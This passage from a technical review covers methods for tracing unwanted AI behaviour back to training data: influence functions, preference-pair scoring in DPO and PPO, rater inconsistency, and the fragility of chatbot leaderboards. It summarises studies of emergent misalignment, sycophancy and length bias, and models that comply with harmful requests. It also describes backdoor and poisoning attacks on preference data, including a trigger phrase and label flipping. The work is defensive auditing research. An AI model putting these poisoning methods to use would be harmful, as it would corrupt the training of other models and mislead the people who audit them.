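∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹gₙ,

with EK-FAC approximating H. The aim is to find examples that strengthen the trait, not just examples that share words with the test answer. Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. Projection Difference compares the concept's activation on the training answer with its activation on the answer the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter uses only the activation on the training example.

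| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two influence methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the full difference is larger.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers used separate datasets of biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, and half of each dataset was harmless. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, and retrained. Another language model then scored the models' answers for malice or flattery.

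Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait. Concept Influence generally separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. The shortcuts worked well when the training topic resembled the test questions, and Projection Difference was the best method for flattery on two datasets. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the link between wrong sums and malice is much less direct.

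The advantage was smaller on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction score with a malice score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when more than 10 per cent of the data remained, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when very little did. This evidence suggests trying the method that needs the least computation first.

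All these methods depend on the chosen direction, v. If v mixes malice with informal language, for example, the scores will mix them too. In a small experiment with a 33-million-parameter model, Kowal and colleagues found directions without knowing the target behaviour. They compared the model's internal features before and after a hidden trigger was planted. The best set of directions ranked the planted examples with an average precision of about 0.95. This could help with the backdoors discussed earlier, but it requires a version of the model from before the attack.

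Concept Influence also measures how training data affect a concept's activation rather than its importance to the output, and a concept can be highly active without affecting the answer. An auditor could instead use the derivative of the output along v as the quantity of interest, and the chain rule would still apply. There is very little direct evidence that a few examples can reorder the important features of a large language model. Kowal and colleagues retrained language models but measured traits in the models' answers, while Shiffman and colleagues measured changes in a ranking but used a separate regression for each gene. A direct test would require retraining a language model without the suspect examples and comparing its feature rankings over several random seeds.

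## Auditing the preferences that train language models, 2024 to 2026

Kowal and colleagues ranked individual training answers by how much each one strengthened a trait. Much of a chatbot's later training uses preference pairs instead. A pair affects the model only through the difference between its two responses, and its influence score depends on that difference too.

### The influence of one preference pair

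Suppose an auditor wants to know how a reward model's loss on a set of validation pairs would change if one training pair counted for more. For training pair n, let dₙ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let uₙ be the gradient of dₙ:

uₙ = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected).

The loss on the pair is −log σ(dₙ). Its derivative with respect to dₙ is −(1 − σ(dₙ)), so its gradient with respect to the parameters is

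gₙ = −(1 − σ(dₙ)) uₙ.

The gradient of the validation loss is a sum of terms of the same form, one for each validation pair j. Inserting both into the influence formula gives the score

−(1 − σ(dₙ)) Σⱼ (1 − σ(dⱼ)) uⱼᵀH⁻¹uₙ.

Min and colleagues use this formula and sign convention, so a positive score marks a harmful pair, meaning that giving it more weight would raise the validation loss. A pair gets a positive score when its uₙ points away from those of the validation pairs. A pair whose label the model predicts with confidence gets a score near zero, because 1 − σ(dₙ) is small. The score can therefore miss a wrong label that the reward model has memorised, much as an outlier with high leverage can have a small residual.

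A correct label can also get a harmful score. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and accuracy, uₙ lists how much longer and more accurate the chosen response is than the rejected one, and H is the identity matrix. A labeller prefers a response that is 3 units longer and 1 unit more accurate, so uₙ is (3, 1). In the only validation pair, the chosen response is 1 unit shorter and 1 unit more accurate, or (−1, 1). The inner product is −2, so the training pair looks harmful even though the labeller chose the more accurate response. If the validation pair differed only in accuracy, (0, 1), the inner product would be 1 and the same training pair would look helpful.

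The formula also shows that flipping a label has a larger effect than removing the pair. Removal subtracts the pair's gradient, −(1 − σ(dₙ))uₙ. Flipping also adds σ(dₙ)uₙ, so the total change in the gradient is uₙ whatever the model's current prediction. To first order, flipping has twice the effect of removal if the model gives the recorded winner a 50 per cent chance, ten times the effect at 90 per cent, and only slightly more at 1 per cent.

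In DPO, dₙ is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The starting model π₀ is frozen and has no gradient, which leaves

uₙ = β [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If two responses open with the same sentence, the tokens in that sentence contribute identical gradients, which cancel. Two long answers that differ in only a few words can therefore have a small uₙ, even if their separate gradients are large. An arbitrary label on such a pair usually does little harm. An auditor who scored only the chosen response would miss the cancellation.

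### Planted length and sycophancy bias

Min and colleagues tested their score on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. In one test they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour the longer response. In another they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour the response that other language models rated as more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered the user or agreed too readily. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each altered dataset.

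The validation set for the length bias test contained 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short. The set for the sycophancy test contained 171 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and objective.

Min and colleagues approximated H⁻¹ with DataInf, the method that did badly on Kachler and colleagues' toxicity task. DataInf needs only inner products of gradients, but each gradient has 42 million entries even with low-rank adapters, and storing 100,000 gradients would take 16 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by putting its entries in a random order, multiplying them by random numbers and adding them up in equal-sized bins. This leaves about 65,000 entries and approximately preserves the inner products. Each gradient shrinks from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so all 100,000 fit in about 26 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours,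 and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours because it had to compute the gradients twice.

The detector flags every pair whose score exceeds a threshold. Min and colleagues measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Two of the alternative methods measured the distance between a training pair and the validation pairs, and two others measured the reward model's confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged directly which response was more helpful. Because they gave one verdict per pair, with no threshold to adjust, the researchers compared detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

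| Comparison | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of influence scores | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| AUC of distance and confidence scores | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Advantage in detection rate over GPT-4o | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Advantage in detection rate over Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.9% |

An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms, because most labels are unflipped. Suppose the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of the unflipped pairs would then catch 46 per cent of the flipped ones. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, the auditor would have to read about 456 flipped pairs and about 1,402 unflipped ones. About a quarter of the flagged pairs would be flipped, roughly four times the share in the whole dataset.

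The planted bias makes the task easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which bias to look for and built a validation set that favoured its opposite. Detection got worse when they replaced this set with a general one or with one that shared the bias. AUC fell to 0.620 when the validation pairs came from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. But 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough to detect the bias accurately. An expert could realistically label that many, provided the auditor already suspects a bias towards length or flattery.

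Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels, using the validation set of short responses. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 flagged pairs mislabelled, as mentioned earlier, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 tied. This survey is better evidence than the planted flips because nobody created the mistakes for the test. It also suggests that some of the detector's "false alarms" in the planted tests were real errors. The 38 correct labels may include pairs like the example above, where the longer response really was better.

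Accuracy on the short-response and objective-response sets rose after the researchers flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs and retrained. But they had used the same sets to choose those pairs, so the gains are weak evidence of higher accuracy on other preferences.

### Guiding a labeller

In another experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores as feedback for a labeller. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had labelled 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who had labelled 8,218. Both based their choices on human ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. She would therefore narrowly prefer a response rated 1 point higher for correctness even if it was rated 3 points higher for verbosity, because 1.04 − 0.99 is above zero.

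The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each of his pairs by its influence on the model's loss on Alice's labels. A support vector machine then used the four ratings to separate Bob's helpful pairs from his harmful ones, and this separation gave Bob new weights. Bob never saw Alice's weights or the ratings behind her labels.

This raised Bob's agreement with Alice by 15.8 per cent across five starting strategies, but it raised the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2 per cent. Distance-based scores made both worse. The method again worked with about 50 of Alice's pairs.

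The experiment had no human labellers. Bob and Alice shared the same ratings and differed only in how they combined them, whereas real labellers may disagree about whether an answer is correct. A person also can't update four numerical weights after reading thousands of influence scores. Min and colleagues suggest that a labeller would more realistically look at a few of the most and least influential pairs, but they didn't test this.

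### Removing the worst tenth of a dataset

An auditor who has flagged too many pairs to read could delete them instead. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this on TL;DR, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and discarded the texts being summarised. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model, calculated each training pair's average influence on 100 randomly chosen validation pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

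Removing 10 per cent of the pairs gave the largest improvement, 1.5 per cent in test accuracy, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this was not statistically significant compared with training on the full dataset. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 65 per cent, for example, has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The gain may also be overstated because it is the best result over several fractions removed. Influence scores did better than the other pruning methods when 10 per cent of the pairs were removed. Removing 15 per cent gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset, which is more secure evidence that some of the data was unnecessary.

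The study also compared influence scores with plain gradient similarity, which leaves out H⁻¹. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence scores at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 per cent of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, compared with roughly 56 per cent for influence scores. The two methods agreed closely on which pairs were worst but hardly at all on which were best. Given their agreement on the worst pairs, noise may well explain much of why only influence scores beat random removal at finding harmful ones.

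Discarding the original texts also limits the conclusion. A labeller may have rejected a well-written summary because it was false, but the reward model could not detect the error without them. Some labels that looked like noise may therefore have been correct.

### Pairs that look too helpful

Deleting the most harmful pairs assumes that a better score always means a better training pair. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for DPO with 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They scored each pair against 3,000 validation pairs, replacing H with the identity matrix. They divided the training pairs into three equal groups, continued training two small language models on each group separately, and measured the results on another 300 pairs.

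Training on the most harmful third increased the loss on the further pairs and pushed the average margin d below zero, so the model tended to prefer the rejected responses. Training on the most helpful third lowered the loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss and increased the margin.

The loss can rise even when the average margin rises, because extra margin barely lowers the loss on a pair that the model already orders correctly. Suppose one pair's margin rises from 2 to 6 and another's falls from 0.5 to −1. The average margin rises by 1.25, but the loss falls by only 0.12 on the first pair and rises by 0.84 on the second, which the model now orders wrongly. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting to a narrow group of pairs, since the validation set is an imperfect record of what people prefer.

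Their *truncated influence function* therefore keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper limit. Filtering 5,000 pairs this way takes about 10 hours for a model with a billion parameters, so they developed a substitute that takes about 5 minutes and needs no gradients for scoring. It measures how much lower the loss on the pair is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set, as well as the current margin d, and keeps the pair only if both values fall in their middle ranges.

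After DPO on the full UltraFeedback training set, a language-model judge preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to those of the starting model 77.6 per cent of the time. Training on only the selected 64 per cent of pairs raised this win rate to 84.0 per cent, while training on only the discarded pairs gave 64.3 per cent. Filtering with an external reward model, a simpler method, gave 82.7 per cent, so the advantage of the selected pairs was small here. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same test, the win rate was 67.3 per cent with the selected pairs, 64.2 with the external reward model and 61.4 with all the data.

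Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same pair can help one model and harm another. This is possible because uₙ and 1 − σ(dₙ) in the formula both depend on the model's current parameters. Their method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models of the same family. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which selects the same pairs for every model, helped the Llama model throughout but reduced the Qwen model's win rate on one benchmark from 62.1 to 52.2 per cent. Retraining both models with and without the same pair would be a more direct test, but these results are enough to question using one influence ranking for several models.

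An influence score describes what a preference pair would do to a particular model at a particular point in training, so the same pair can be harmful for Llama and helpful for Qwen. If a labeller misread the question, however, the label is wrong for every model. A harmful score therefore can't by itself show that a pair is corrupted.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to preference pairs

The tests so far start from a loss over many validation pairs. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a specific bad behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but usually refused the same request without that instruction. Before DPO,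 the model almost always refused both versions.

Their method represents a change in behaviour as a direction in the activations of the model before DPO. They feed this model the new, harmful answer and the old refusal to the same prompt, average the activations at one layer over each answer, and take the difference between the averages. For a training pair, they subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. This second difference resembles the gradient difference uₙ but doesn't require computing gradients. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

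To find the direction of the unwanted behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that led only the model after DPO to give a harmful answer, and only when the instruction was added. They averaged the 150 directions and ranked all 378,341 training pairs. Many of the highest-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, a chosen response that complied and a rejected response that refused. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels had come from an automatic process in which GPT-4o graded responses from 20 language models.

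The researchers then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. For comparison, they adapted LESS to pairs by comparing each pair's DPO loss gradient with those of 150 pairs that favoured the harmful behaviour. They also asked a language model to rate how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts with an added instruction. The rate was 7.63 per cent with the original data.

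| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS, adapted to DPO | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

The activation method gave the lowest rates with 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data. LESS did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs or switched 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients describe small local effects and become less reliable far down the ranking. An auditor who wants a short list to read has little reason in these results to prefer activations over gradients, apart from the price. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with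 toxicity ratings.

Random removal gave rates between 6.67 and 8.18 per cent, so a difference of about one percentage point between retrained models may mean very little. The published error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Switching needs particular caution, because switching 30,000 random labels lowered the rate to 4.96 per cent, a reduction 45 per cent as large as the one achieved with the activation ranking. Random switching probably weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful behaviour. Switching labels chosen by the activation ranking also lowered the score on a test of school mathematics from 72.5 to 68.2 per cent, whereas removal had no clear effect on that score.

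Removing whole sources reduced harmful answers even more. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four language models whose chosen responses were most overrepresented among the highest-ranked pairs, and removed every pair whose chosen response came from one of them. With the activation ranking, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.33 per cent. A variant that compared each pair with the 150 directions separately and took the highest similarity lowered it to 1.17 per cent. This approach is useful when the influential pairs share a cause, because the auditor can correct the process that produced them instead of checking thousands of labels.

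Clustering can also help when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri compared the directions for a random sample of ordinary user prompts with those for a random sample of training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group contained the harmful compliance, while others showed that the model had started putting titles in bold and giving longer replies to greetings. A person still had to read the groups and decide which mattered. The retraining tests cover only this model family and one harmful behaviour, largely because few developers release everything needed to repeat them.

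### Scoring rollouts in reinforcement learning

DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but reinforcement learning creates new training data as it goes. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model learns from successive batches of its own scored answers, with a limit on how far each update can go. An answer together with its reward is called a *rollout*. The updated model generates the next batch, so removing one rollout would also change every later batch.

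*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) dealt with this by estimating influence over a short stretch of training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply a similar idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. Before each update, they compute the gradient of the PPO loss for each rollout and take its inner product with the gradient of the loss on a validation set of good worked solutions. They discard rollouts with negative inner products, because training on them would push the model away from those solutions, and weight the rest in proportion to their inner products.

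They compared this with ordinary PPO and two other training methods, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method gave a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 55.7 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly after ordinary PPO and 68.3 per cent after PPO with influence scores. Discarding rollouts at random worked less well than using the scores. However, ordinary PPO did not use the validation solutions, so part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from removing harmful rollouts.

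Shu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for faulty reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers. It found more in rollouts with negative influence scores than in those with positive ones. The faults included wrong intermediate steps, nonsense and missing calculations. The reward function could not penalize them because it checked only the final answer.

This experiment used no human preferences. If a reward model supplied the rewards, the same method could show which rollouts pushed the language model towards a bad habit, but not which labels led the reward model to reward it. To find those labels, an auditor would have to calculate the influence of each preference pair on the reward given to those rollouts.

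### Poisoned preference data

None of the pairs in these experiments came from an attacker. Poisoning attacks use manipulated examples. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes similar attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback and reports that larger models are not inherently more resistant.

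The trigger for a backdoor can look ordinary. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests for such attacks, adds the question "What do you think?" to the end of a user's prompt and uses poisoned pairs to teach the model to respond differently when the question is present. An attack can also work without a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (2023) flipped selected labels to make the trained model write longer answers. The answers got longer, but the measures of safety got only slightly worse, and a reward model trained on clean data even scored the answers slightly higher.

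These examples show why an auditor using influence scores needs a suitable quantity of interest. As with the backdoored images, pairs that matter only when the trigger is present may get scores near zero on an ordinary validation set. In the attack on answer length, a validation set about safety would reveal little. Min and colleagues' set of short, helpful responses might work well, but the auditor would have to suspect length before choosing it.

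Detection is harder still because so few pairs are poisoned. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, a dataset of 15,000 pairs contains only 75 poisoned ones. With a 10 per cent false alarm rate, a detector with the same AUC as Min and colleagues' length test, 0.80, and normally distributed scores as before would flag more than 1,500 pairs, of which about 35 would be poisoned. It could find fewer in a real attack, since an attacker may choose pairs that stand out less than random flips, or more, since a group of similar pairs may be easier to recognise together.

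The direct evidence is limited. Min and colleagues planted biases that labellers might plausibly have, and Xiao and Aranguri studied accidental contamination. Kowal and colleagues found planted examples, but only in a very small model. *SAFER* lists several other defences, mostly filters based on rules or on the outputs of several models. Its own method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features inside a reward model that respond to safety, then identifies the preference pairs that affect those features most.

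Poisoned data may be more dangerous for reward models than for the language models they help train. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained both kinds of model on the same 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice. On 799 test pairs, the reward models preferred harmful responses much more often than the language models did, including those trained with DPO. The comparison isn't exact, because the study measured a reward model's preference by the score it gave each response and a language model's by the response's average log-probability. The training pairs were also purpose-made, so the study doesn't show what a small share of such pairs would do in a large, mostly clean dataset.

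### Raters who contradict themselves

All these methods treat the validation labels as a standard, but the people who supply such labels sometimes rate similar items inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person had given to the same or very similar items. They used two datasets with scores from 0 to 100, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, 240 of 673 (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

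Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which somebody had given inconsistent scores to identical responses. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to the replies to two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The researchers classed 25 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Four seemed to result from misreading the task, and one from a genuine but unsettled opinion.

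Raters' beliefs about a system can also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences.

In PluriHarms, such inconsistency looked systematic, so it might not average out even over many raters. People who were less consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistent raters were hard to identify in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency.

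This does not show that the remaining raters were right. A rater who scores nearly every prompt above 90 can't produce a difference of 15 points, so strict raters may look consistent only because they use the top of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters would then partly mean removing lenient ones. The PluriHarms comparisons also come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the two prompts differed somewhat in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

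Asking a labeller the same question again can help an auditor decide what to do with a pair that has a harmful influence score. If the answer changes, the original label was weak evidence. If it stays the same, the label may reflect a minority preference or a different understanding of the question. For example, one labeller may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Consistency checks can't detect this difference, so the auditor would have to ask labellers how they interpret the question.

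A validation set can make a stable minority preference look like labelling errors. Suppose 90 of 100 labellers prefer response A to response B and 10 prefer B. A reward model fitted to these labels predicts a 90 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer A. If experts choose A in every validation pair, all 10 labels for B get harmful scores, and removing them raises the predicted chance to 100 per cent. If the validation labels instead have the same 90 to 10 split as the training labels, the validation gradient at the fit is 90 × (−0.1) + 10 × 0.9 = 0, and every label gets a score of zero.

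## Removing votes from chatbot leaderboards, 2025 and 2026

A leaderboard is much easier to audit than a reward model. It has one score per chatbot, the fit is fast, and a removal test can always end with an exact refit. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, which appeared in 2025 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick adapted AMIP, which estimates the most that removing a small share of the data can change a result. They applied it to seven sets of votes on chatbots and two sets of sports results.

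### From votes to a refitted ranking

Because the Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression, the influence of vote n on the scores follows from Pregibon's diagnostics:

(XᵀVX)⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ),

where yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is its fitted chance of winning. This gives one number per model, and the influence on the gap between models i and j is the number for i minus the number for j.

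Huang and colleagues handled ties as Chatbot Arena does, entering each decisive vote twice and each tie once as a win and once as a loss. A tie therefore contributes (1 − pₙ) + (0 − pₙ) = 2(½ − pₙ), while a decisive vote contributes 2(yₙ − pₙ), so the fit counts a tie as half a win. A tie between two equally rated models has no influence, but a tie with a much weaker model counts against the favourite.

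An auditor may care about the top five as well as first place. Five models are the top five exactly when each of them outscores every model outside the group. With 64 models there are 5 × 59 = 295 such pairs, and the top five changes only if at least one pair reverses. For the top k of M models, there are k(M − k) pairs to check. The search has six steps:

1. Fit the ranking to all the votes.
2. List the pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the smallest score gap.
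3. For the first pair on the list, compute the influence of every vote on the gap, including votes between other models.
4. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to the allowed number.
5. Remove them and refit the ranking exactly.
6. If the two models have changed places, stop and report the votes. Otherwise, move on to the next pair.

The pairs with the smallest gaps are the most likely to reverse, so the search often ends early. On about 50,000 votes, checking both first place and the top five took under three minutes on a laptop. The refit rules out false alarms, and in all nine datasets, removing the votes the method selected changed the leader. But the method adds up the influence of each vote, so it can miss votes that mask one another.

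### Why upsets matter

Suppose model A has 500 votes against an equal opponent and 500 against a weak one that it beats 95 per cent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the opponents' scores fixed. The curvature for A's score, also known as the information, is

500 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 148.75.

Removing a loss to the equal opponent raises A's score by about 0.5/148.75, or 0.0034. Removing a loss to the weak opponent raises it by 0.95/148.75, or 0.0064, nearly twice as much. The full set of effects is listed below.

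| Result removed from A's record | Against the equal opponent | Against the weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | +0.0034 | +0.0064 |
| Tie | 0 | +0.0030 |
| Win | −0.0034 | −0.0003 |

Chatbot Arena displays scores on a scale where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so 0.0064 is about 1.1 points. One loss to the weak opponent lowers A's score as much as 19 wins over that opponent raise it.

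This explains which votes a search for a new leader tends to select. To put the runner-up first, an analyst can remove the leader's wins or the runner-up's losses. Each of the leader's wins has a pull of at most 0.5, because the fit gives the leader at least an even chance against every other model. The runner-up's losses to weak models have a pull of almost 1. Removing a vote between the two contenders can matter just as much, because it raises one score and lowers the other. If both have records like A's and have rarely been compared with each other, removing one such vote changes the gap by about 0.0067.

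The paper's formula has an extra factor of pₙ(1 − pₙ), which seems to be a misprint. Oyarhoseini and colleagues derive the same influence without it. With the extra factor, the loss to the weak opponent would matter less than the loss to the equal one, and the search would be unlikely to start with upsets, although it did on the real data.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The next table gives the number of removals that changed the top-ranked model or team. Vision Arena compares models that answer questions about images, WebDev Arena compares models that build web applications, and Search Arena compares models that search the web. MT-bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. Its 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. The last column comes from a later analysis of six of the same datasets and a nearly identical version of Vision Arena.

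| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games | Removed by Huang and colleagues | Share | Removed by Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 |
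| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | – |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | 6 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

Both teams confirmed their results by refitting. If they fitted the same rankings, the smaller count is the better upper limit on the number of removals needed. The tenfold difference for WebDev Arena is hard to explain by the search alone, since the methods are so similar, and the two fits may have differed in some detail. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that removing well under 1 per cent of the votes can change first place on several crowdsourced leaderboards.

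In the basketball data, removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed which team came first. The data cover the 50 teams with the most games over the league's whole history, and the best of them have very similar records. Game scores don't depend on voters who might misclick, so a ranking can evidently be this fragile even without careless voting.

On Chatbot Arena, the two models that swapped places were gpt-4-0125-preview and gpt-4-1106-preview. The two removed votes were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker ones.

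In one, the prompt asked how to write Python classes that other people could install. The GPT-4 preview gave a long guide with code for each step, but the voter preferred Vicuna-13b's shorter outline, which broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a computer science student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. The GPT-4 preview's suggestions included a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. The voter preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th and mostly suggested chatbots, recommendation systems and similar projects that have little to do with C++.

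Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate how easily a user could tell the answers apart, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one clearly better). It rated the two pairs 4.5 and 5, and picked the GPT-4 answer as better both times. In MIT News' *Study*, published in February 2026, Broderick suggested that such voters may have misclicked, paid little attention or not known which answer was better. A voter might also have preferred a short answer about Python.

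These two votes are weak evidence about the quality of the other votes. The method tends to select upsets, so the votes it returns will usually look odd. It has no access to the prompts or answers. Any other loss by the same preview to Vicuna-13b has the same influence in the fit, so the choice between those losses is arbitrary. To estimate how often such upsets are mistakes, an auditor would have to read a random sample of them.

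### Human judges, language-model judges and score margins

The same search gave the following counts for larger groups of top models on Chatbot Arena.

| Removals needed to change the top k | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by the public | 2 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Votes by a language model | 9 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the removed votes fit the pattern in the example. To change the public's top five, the search removed three wins by the fifth-placed model over a leading GPT-4 preview. To change the top ten, it removed one vote in which tenth-placed Gemini Pro beat eleventh-placed Mixtral. To change the top twenty, it removed a loss to Vicuna-13b. Every removed vote was decisive and involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Votes between other models can also affect the gap, as in the earlier example with three models, but their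 influence was evidently too small for the search to select them.

Neither human nor language-model judges consistently produced more robust rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing the public's ranking required removing a smaller share of votes than changing the language model's, at every k except 3. On MT-bench, the language model's ranking was more fragile than the experts' at every k tested. The language model's ranking on Chatbot Arena was nearly as fragile as the public's, even though a language model doesn't misclick or lose interest, which suggests that careless voting is not the main cause of the fragility.

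The gap between the top scores matters more. Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model and repeated the test. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they also took out the models in third to fifth place, it required removing 63, still only about 0.1 per cent of the original votes.

The 63 removals on Chatbot Arena are 0.11 per cent of its 57,477 votes, far below the 2.74 per cent for the expert votes on MT-bench. The paper attributes the difference to MT-bench's expert judges and better questions, but part of it arises because Chatbot Arena spreads its votes over more models. MT-bench has six models, so each takes part in a third of the votes on average, or about 1,100. Chatbot Arena has 64, and each takes part in only about 1,800 votes on average. The 92 removals on MT-bench are therefore 8 per cent of an average model's votes,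 and the 63 on Chatbot Arena are 3.5 per cent. By this measure the difference is about twofold rather than 25-fold, or somewhat more if the Chatbot Arena leader had an above-average number of votes. The models on MT-bench also differ more in ability. GPT-4 led Claude-v1 there by a clear margin, whereas the top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same product. Separating the effect of the judges from that of the models would require giving both groups of judges the same pairs of answers.

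### Random removal and confidence intervals

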